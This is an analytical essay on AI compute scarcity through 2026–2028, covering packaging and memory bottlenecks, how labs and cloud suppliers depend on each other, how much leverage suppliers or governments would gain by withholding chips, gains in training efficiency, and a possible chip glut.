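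Running more copies of an AI researcher may not help as much as the hundredfold example implies. In an experiment by METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. They found cheap improvements at first but had nearly stopped making progress after spending a few thousand dollars per run. Returns to spending on human labour fell much more slowly. The agents' results come from a single run, so they are only suggestive.

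Anthropic has published the most about its own pace, though all of its figures are self-reported. The gains are smaller on measures closer to actual progress. Its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, while staff estimated a fourfold gain in output. In August, Anthropic did not believe that AI had even doubled the speed of its research, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). In its July assessment of Claude Opus 5, Anthropic said the model was "not close to substituting" for its research staff and did not cross its threshold for dramatic acceleration.

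A month after the August report, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research and development AI does. Claude led 26% of this work in August, up from less than 1% in February. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, "leads" means completing most of a task from a general instruction under human oversight, and Claude was not fully autonomous in any area measured. Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal data, which would make later figures easier to trust.

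Anthropic's comparison with research done without AI allows a rough check with the formula, if compute is the same in both cases. If labour quadrupled and output less than doubled, s would be below 1. But if staff overestimated their gain and labour only tripled, an s of 2 would also fit. Anthropic's experience is therefore compatible with both sides of the argument.

It's also unclear whether compute is the main limit on Anthropic's research at present. Anthropic names human review of code as the new bottleneck. Compute is a possible limit in two of its three scenarios. In one, which Anthropic thinks unlikely, progress stalls, possibly because there are too few chips or too little energy. In the other, AI systems build their own successors, and either compute or the speed of discovering more efficient algorithms limits progress. Anthropic's use of its chips does suggest that it values them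 for research, since it rationed customers' access in early 2026 when it could have trained less.

Chips matter less if human work is the bottleneck. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) derives a limit on research capacity for a lab in which AI can do only some research tasks. With an elasticity of 0.5 between tasks, automating half of them can at most quadruple research capacity, and automating 90% can raise it at most a hundredfold, however much effective compute the lab has. A lab near this limit would gain little from new chips, so a supplier that withheld them would have little influence over its research.

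### Refusing new chips and taking back old ones

How much a supplier can slow a lab's research by refusing new chips depends heavily on s. If s is 0.5, doubling the compute for experiments at the lab with a hundredfold increase in research labour would raise its output from 1.98 to 3.92, so a refusal would leave it with about half the output it could have had. If s is 2, the same doubling would raise output by only 8%. The lab would also lose the chance to run more AI researchers on the new chips, but it could partly make up for that by making its AI researchers more efficient.

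Taking back chips that a lab already uses would slow its research whatever the value of s. With half its chips, a lab can run only half as many experiments and half as many AI researchers, and halving both inputs in the formula halves the output. The lab's human staff would soften the loss, but the lab would also have fewer chips for serving customers. A lab that lost all its chips could not train models, however good its researchers were.

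Most of the suppliers and governments in the earlier cases can more easily refuse new chips than take back old ones. Amazon and Google can decline to extend their contracts with Anthropic but have few lawful ways to end them early. Bans on selling chips to China don't stop the use of chips already installed there. There are two exceptions. SpaceX can give Anthropic notice from early 2027, and the American rule on foreign data centres could end Chinese labs' access to chips they already rent.

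Better software would eventually weaken a government's power to restrain a lab by taking back its chips. If a lab's training methods became four times as efficient, it could lose three quarters of its chips and still train a model as good as its previous one. A government that waited until a lab was far ahead might therefore have to take back nearly all of the lab's chips to stop it from building the kind of model that had caused concern.

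## How long the scarcity is likely to last

Withholding chips can restrain a lab only while chips are scarce, the lab depends on other companies for them, and those companies can afford to refuse. Any of these conditions could end while the others continue. A lab might own all its data centres while chips are still scarce, or keep renting from a supplier that earns too much from the lab's business to refuse.

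### Which bottlenecks could ease first

Advanced packaging, the step that joins memory to the processor, will probably ease before the other bottlenecks, but it had not by summer 2026. On 16 July, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, called the company's packaging capacity "extremely tight" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). But TSMC is expanding fast. Industry estimates in Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* put its packaging capacity at over 106,000 wafers (the silicon discs on which chips are made) a month in 2026, with a target of 227,000 in 2027. Taiwanese press reports relayed by TecnoAndroid's *TSMC CoWoS* (2026) describe a slower expansion, from 130,000 a month at the end of 2026 to 260,000 at the end of 2028.

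Which of these is right affects how short supply will be in 2027. The research firm DIGITIMES expects TSMC's customers to want about 180,000 wafers a month that year, according to 聯合新聞網's *2027年先進封裝晶片由台積電主導 CoWoS 外溢帶動 OSAT 需求增5.5倍*. If monthly capacity rises steadily from 130,000 to 227,000 wafers over the year, it will average about 178,000, almost enough to meet that demand. On the slower path, it would average about 162,000, leaving a tenth of the demand unmet.

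Which path TSMC takes may depend on its suppliers, which now need as long as eight months to deliver some tools, up from three to six. Some customers are turning to Intel, whose rival packaging method could handle the equivalent of 15,000 to 20,000 wafers a month in 2027 and more than twice as many in 2028. Amazon plans to use it for some of its Trainium 3 chips in the first half of 2027, and Google plans to use it for a new TPU a year later.

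Intel's packaging helps only customers who can get processors to put in it. Chen (2026), in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*, reported in September that TSMC's most advanced production lines were also short of capacity and that Nvidia and Apple still took most of what was available. TSMC is reportedly considering charging 5% to 10% more for advanced wafers in 2027, and customers who want more than their allocation could pay up to 25% more. TSMC presumably would not consider these increases if it expected to have much spare capacity.

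Memory will probably stay short for longer. In August SK Hynix's chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, predicted a shortage until the end of 2030 and said he saw no sign of oversupply, according to 金融界's *SK海力士CEO：内存芯片短缺将持续至2030年* (2026). In March the chairman of its parent, SK Group, had said that supply was more than 20% below demand and that new wafer capacity takes at least four to five years to add. Tom's Hardware's *SK Group chairman says memory chip shortage will last until 2030* (2026) adds that neither Samsung's next large plant nor Micron's new one in Hiroshima will start production before about 2028.

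SK Hynix profits when customers believe its forecast that the memory shortage will last until 2030, because they then sign long contracts at high prices. Ganglani (2026), in *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*, reports that such contracts already cover more than half of the company's capacity for 2027 and 2028. The contracts are better evidence than the forecast because the buyers have committed money, but they are evidence only for those two years.

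SK Hynix's spending on factories is oddly low for a company that expects four more years of shortage. It plans to invest at least 40 trillion won ($30 billion) in capacity in 2026, less than half the operating profit it made in the third quarter alone. It may have little choice, because memory plants take years to build however much money a company has. But its managers may also fear a glut, since gluts have badly hurt the memory business several times. If all three large producers build cautiously for that reason, the shortage will last longer.

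Power and construction are harder to forecast because they depend on local politics as well as equipment. Some large gas turbines take more than five years to arrive, so developers who have not ordered any will probably see little relief before the 2030s. The supply of skilled labour also grows slowly, since an American electrician usually trains for four or five years. Large companies can still build quickly. Microsoft opened 24 data centres in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Microsoft beats expectations fuelled by Azure cloud business* (2026).

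If data center construction and power supply fall behind chip production, chipmakers could have unsold chips while labs are still short of usable compute. A fall in chip sales would therefore be poor evidence that the scarcity had ended. The rental price of chips already in operation is a better guide, and according to Epoch AI it rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026.

On this evidence, compute will very likely stay scarce through 2027. New memory plants and rival packaging could ease the shortage substantially from 2028, unless demand has grown faster than supply by then.

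### How soon two labs could use most of the supply

The leading labs may run short of compute even if total supply grows quickly, because their own needs are growing faster. In 2025 OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled while the world's stock of AI compute tripled. Epoch AI considered a scenario in which OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's compute and both rates continue. The two labs' share would grow by a third each year, reaching about 47% after three years.

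| Years from the start | World compute | The two labs' compute | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 20% |
| 1 | 3 | 0.8 | 27% |
| 2 | 9 | 3.2 | 36% |
| 3 | 27 | 12.8 | 47% |
| 4 | 81 | 51.2 | 63% |
| 5 | 243 | 204.8 | 84% |

If the two labs' share starts at 20% and grows by a third each year, it doubles about every 2.4 years (log 2 ÷ log (4/3)) and passes 80% after 4.8 years. Epoch AI put their share at 15% to 20% at the end of 2025. Starting from 15%, the share would reach 40% and 80% each a year later than if it started from 20%.

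The result depends much more on the growth rates. OpenAI expected its data centre capacity to reach "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, up from 1.9 at the end of 2025. If that means 12 gigawatts, its power capacity would grow about 2.5-fold a year, compared with threefold in 2025. Better chips turned that threefold growth in power into fourfold growth in computing capacity. With the same gain from chips, 2.5-fold growth in power would give about 3.3-fold growth in computing capacity. If both labs grew at that rate and the world's computing capacity kept tripling each year, their share would take more than six years to double. Anthropic has been growing faster than OpenAI, so the actual time is probably somewhere in between.

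At first the labs can grow by taking over chips that others use, as Anthropic did with Colossus 1, but this gets harder as others have fewer chips left. Once the labs use most of the supply, their compute can grow only as fast as the industry makes and installs new chips.

For the labs to keep quadrupling their compute after that, the whole industry's compute would have to quadruple too. Epoch AI estimates that capital spending would then have to more than double every year, even though each dollar buys better chips over time. Even if spending only doubled each year, it would grow from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027 to $8 trillion in 2030, or close to 8% of today's world output. Epoch AI thinks this would be possible only if AI were already speeding up the whole economy dramatically.

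AI progress would continue through a slowdown of this kind. If spending stayed flat, companies would still add chips every year, each generation would be better than the last, and labs could keep improving their methods. But a lab used to quadrupling its compute every year would have to make choices it could previously avoid, such as whether to train a larger model or serve more customers.

A larger share would also make the labs and their suppliers more dependent on each other. If a lab that uses a tenth of the world's compute loses a supplier, it can look for replacement chips among many other users. If it uses 40%, hardly anyone else has enough compute to replace a large supplier. The supplier would also struggle to replace the lab, because no other tenant is big enough to fill the empty buildings.

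### What cheaper training changes

Better methods let a lab reach a given level of capability with fewer chips. In the 2024 paper *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the training compute required had halved about every eight months, a nearly threefold reduction each year. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated a faster rate of about sixfold a year, but with a range from 1 (no improvement) to 50.

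Suppose training a model today takes 100,000 chips for three months. If the number of chips needed falls threefold a year, a lab could train an equally good model two years from now with about 11,000. If it falls sixfold a year, the lab would need about 2,800, and at the top of Epoch AI's range it would need 40. These estimates are too far apart for anyone to say with confidence how long a restriction based on the number of chips would keep a particular capability out of reach.

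In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown distinguish two effects of such gains. The access effect is that more developers can afford to reach a given level of performance, and the performance effect is that every developer gets a better model from the compute it already has. The labs with the most compute therefore tend to reach new capabilities first, and others follow when the cost has fallen.

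A lab with a hundredth of the leader's chips could match the leader's current model after about 4.2 years at threefold gains a year, or 2.6 years at sixfold. By then the leader would have used the same methods on far more chips to train something better. Scarcity thus limits developers most at the frontier, and less the further below it they aim. A government that withheld chips could delay a small developer's access to a dangerous capability, but after a few years it would have to stop people from using the capability instead.

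The wait is often much shorter in practice, because a follower can copy more than training methods. Open-weight models trail closed ones by only a few months, partly because of distillation, in which one model is trained on another's outputs. The leader's advantage would also shrink on any task where models can get about as good as anyone needs. Once several companies have models that write adequate customer emails, a company with more chips will not be able to offer much better emails.

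Gains in efficiency have not reduced total demand for compute so far. Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news site, reports that Amazon's Bedrock service processed nearly 17 times as many tokens as a year earlier, while the largest American companies spent almost seven times as much on it. The two figures cover different groups of customers, but together they suggest that tokens became cheaper and customers bought many more of them. As long as demand responds this strongly to lower prices, better software will let labs do more with their chips without leaving many idle.

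### What labs could own or avoid

A lab that depends less on cloud companies usually depends more on someone else.

| Route | In use | Planned or unproven | Who could still refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owned data centres | Google, Meta and SpaceXAI run their own | Anthropic's plan to lease its own chips in other companies' buildings | Chip designers, TSMC, utilities |
| Custom chips | Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium | OpenAI's chip with Broadcom; Trainium sales outside Amazon's cloud by the end of 2027 | TSMC, memory makers |
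| Data centres in orbit | Tests with very few chips | Google's prototypes, due by early 2027; SpaceX's proposed satellites | Launch companies, chipmakers |
| Training over many sites | Linked sites of one company; small models over the internet | Frontier models over the internet | The owners of the chips |

Owning data centres gives a lab the most independence, but it would cost OpenAI and Anthropic enormous sums. At the price of OpenAI's Abilene site, the roughly $81 billion from Anthropic's public share sale would buy about three gigawatts of capacity, perhaps less than Anthropic already rents. Anthropic also has bills almost as large due by September 2027, so the sale mainly helps it pay its suppliers and borrow less from them.

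A company can also have hardware on its own premises without controlling it. Since 2 December, some of Amazon's cloud customers have been able to run Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in their own data centres. But Amazon still operates the equipment, according to Observer's *Why Andy Jassy Is Building AWS Faster Than Its Sales Are Growing* (2026).

Custom chips make a lab less dependent on Nvidia, but not on the companies that manufacture the chips. DIGITIMES expects TSMC to package 85.8% of the world's high-end AI chips in 2027, whoever designed them. Amazon's plan to sell Trainium outside its own cloud could matter more to labs than designing their own chips, because a lab could then run Amazon's chips in a building it controlled. Amazon could still refuse to sell the lab the next generation, but it could no longer shut off the chips the lab already had.

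Orbital data centres would need no land, and they could run on solar panels instead of a grid connection because a suitable orbit gets almost constant sunlight. The start-up Starcloud launched a satellite with a single Nvidia H100 in November 2025. This is a useful test of whether the chip survives radiation and gets rid of its heat, but a large data centre has hundreds of thousands of chips. In January 2026 SpaceX asked American regulators for permission to launch up to a million satellites for computing. Even if the idea works, the satellites will need the same scarce processors and memory as data centres on the ground, and most labs would have to hire a competitor's rockets to launch them.

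Spreading training over many sites is further along. In ordinary training, each group of chips works on different data, and the groups combine their corrections to the model at every step. This needs very fast connections, which is why labs prefer one huge site. Newer methods let each site train alone for a hundred steps or more before exchanging results, so slower connections are enough. Google said in 2023 that it had trained the largest of its first Gemini models across several data centres, and Microsoft announced in November 2025 that it was linking new sites in Georgia and Wisconsin to train models across them.

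Training over the ordinary internet, on machines with different owners, is possible only on a much smaller scale. In late 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect used computers on three continents to train a model with 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, that took about 6 × 10²² operations, less than a thousandth of California's threshold for frontier models.

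Spreading a training run across several sites makes it harder for any one supplier or town to stop the run, because the lab can continue at the others. It does not reduce the total number of chips the lab needs. A lab that split its work between Amazon and Google would still rent from both, though it could continue more slowly if it lost one. OpenAI and Anthropic will still rent most of their compute in 2028 unless these plans succeed faster than such plans usually do.

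### How much the clouds depend on two customers

OpenAI and Anthropic have promised so much money that their suppliers depend on them too. One measure of this dependence is the labs' share of a supplier's backlog, the revenue that customers have committed to but the supplier has not yet earned. Business Today's *Who is really paying for the AI boom?* (2026) reports the investment bank Jefferies' estimates of the two labs' share of each large cloud provider's backlog in mid-2026. Comparing the labs' known contracts with the backlogs at the end of September gives a rough check on those estimates.

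| Cloud | Backlog, September 2026 | Known commitments of the two labs | Share | Jefferies' estimate, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $578 billion | $248 billion | 43% | 45–50% |
| Microsoft | $677 billion | $281 billion | 42% | 30–40% |
| Google | $561 billion | $114.5 billion (Anthropic only) | 20% | 40% |

The backlog figures come from Wallstreetcn, Freedom Bunker's *MSFT Rises On Azure Beat… But Bookings Shrink And Backlog Stalls* (2026) and La Gazette France's *La publicité ralentit chez Google, l'action dévisse*. The calculated shares for Amazon and Microsoft are somewhat too high because the labs have already used part of what they ordered, but about two fifths is still a reasonable estimate for both.

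Google's share is less clear. The calculated figure is too low because it leaves out OpenAI's contract with Google, whose size nobody has published, but that contract would have to be about as large as Anthropic's for the share to reach 40%. Jefferies may have used an earlier report, relayed in Semafor's *Anthropic increases spending on computing, chips* (2026), that Anthropic would pay Google $200 billion over five years, which would be 36% of the backlog. Anthropic's prospectus later gave a much smaller commitment, so the lower share is probably more accurate.

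Oracle depends even more heavily on a single lab. It expects about $300 billion from OpenAI, according to AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026). Sky News Arabia's *ما مدى واقعية تراكم طلبات بـ1.6 تريليون دولار في مجال الـAI؟* puts Oracle's total backlog at $523 billion at the end of 2025, which would make OpenAI's share 57%.

A backlog overstates how much revenue a cloud provider would lose at once, because the revenue arrives over many years. Jefferies estimated that the two labs accounted for about 6% of Amazon's cloud revenue in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 25% of Azure's and 45% of Google Cloud Platform's, but it expected Amazon's figure to reach 12% to 18% in the next quarter. Microsoft has since reported that OpenAI alone paid it $10 billion in the quarter to September, nearly 11% of Microsoft's total revenue. Infobae's *Microsoft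 recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026) notes that this sum includes Microsoft's share of OpenAI's sales as well as OpenAI's cloud bills.

Cloud companies have to spend most of the money before the labs pay them. In the first nine months of 2026, Amazon's cloud division added around $147 billion of property and equipment, more than its sales of $125.8 billion. Amazon as a whole spent $42.4 billion more than it took in over twelve months, according to Mint's *Amazon's cloud business grows 39%, but $42 billion in cash flows out* (2026). A supplier therefore loses the least money by refusing a lab before construction begins, because after that it has loans to repay and machines that lose value every month.

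Amazon would also damage its own investment if it cut off Anthropic. Its stake in Anthropic was worth about $190 billion at the end of June, according to the Israeli newspaper Globes, more than the $110 billion that Anthropic has promised to spend on Amazon's cloud. Microsoft's stake in OpenAI had fallen to 24% by September, but it is still large enough that cutting off OpenAI would damage Microsoft's investment too.

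Investors react strongly even to small doubts about a lab's income. On 8 October the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was approaching $50 billion, not the $70 billion previously circulated. The figures differed mainly because the higher one included sales through cloud partners. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) records that CoreWeave's shares still fell 8% that day and Oracle's 6%. A supplier that cut off OpenAI could expect a much worse reaction.

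When compute is scarce, suppliers depend less on any one customer. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, said in October that Amazon was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds, and that customers took the capacity almost as soon as it was ready. At that rate Amazon adds about 2.3 million chips a year, and it could easily find other customers for a few thousand that one gave up.

Finding a new tenant for a whole lab's capacity would be much harder. AIStockWire attributes 89% of the signed compute contracts it tracks to OpenAI and Anthropic. This overstates their share of demand, because companies such as Google build for themselves and need no contract. But Microsoft, the third-largest buyer on the list, has signed for only about a tenth as much as either. If Amazon cut off Anthropic, OpenAI would be the company most likely to take all the chips, and Amazon would then depend on OpenAI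 for even more of its income.

A cloud company can refuse a lab small things, such as an early delivery or a discount, but it can hardly refuse everything because it depends on the lab's rent, and the lab knows this. A government is less constrained because its budget does not depend on either lab's rent, though a collapse in AI investment would hurt its country's economy.

### What a glut would change

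A glut could develop even while demand grows. If the world's stock of chips triples in a year and demand only doubles, a third of the chips will stand idle. Several signs in autumn 2026 pointed toward a glut. Microsoft's new cloud and software contracts with business customers fell by 12% from a year earlier, and its backlog stopped growing. SK Hynix's shares were just over 50% below their mid-year peak despite record profits, because investors feared that AI spending would slow. The Bank of Korea warned that South Korean exports could fall as much as $100 billion short of earlier forecasts if big American technology companies cut back.

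The stronger evidence still pointed to growth. In the third quarter, cloud revenue rose 39% at Amazon and 48% at Microsoft, and it doubled at Google. Amazon and Alphabet, Google's parent, expect to spend significantly more on capital projects in 2027, although TheWrap's *YouTube Ad Revenue Jumps 9% in Third Quarter* (2026) describes Wall Street as increasingly hesitant about such spending. Share prices are a poor guide to physical shortages because they can halve just because investors expect profits to stop rising.

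In a glut, suppliers could no longer restrain labs by withholding chips. Smaller labs without long contracts would gain the most. Failed neoclouds would have to sell their hardware, and a developer that could not get 10,000 chips at any price in 2026 might then have several sellers competing for its business.

Even in a glut, OpenAI and Anthropic would still owe their suppliers money under contracts signed at the high prices of the shortage, and they would find it harder to pay if a lack of customers had caused the glut. Their suppliers would then have power over them as creditors. Broadcom's loans to Anthropic, for example, have harsher terms if revenue disappoints. To get its money back, a creditor can demand that a lab cut its research, raise its prices or sell part of the business, and it might well press the lab to release a profitable model sooner.

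The glut would probably pass within a few years, because AI hardware ages quickly. Around three quarters of Microsoft's $45.2 billion of capital spending in the third quarter went on short-lived assets such as memory chips and storage. If cloud providers stopped replacing their chips, the glut would shrink as the old ones became too slow or too expensive to run. The buildings and grid connections would last much longer, so if demand recovered, power would be easier to find than it is now. Labs would be waiting mainly for chips from TSMC and the memory makers, which would have cut back their expansion in the meantime.
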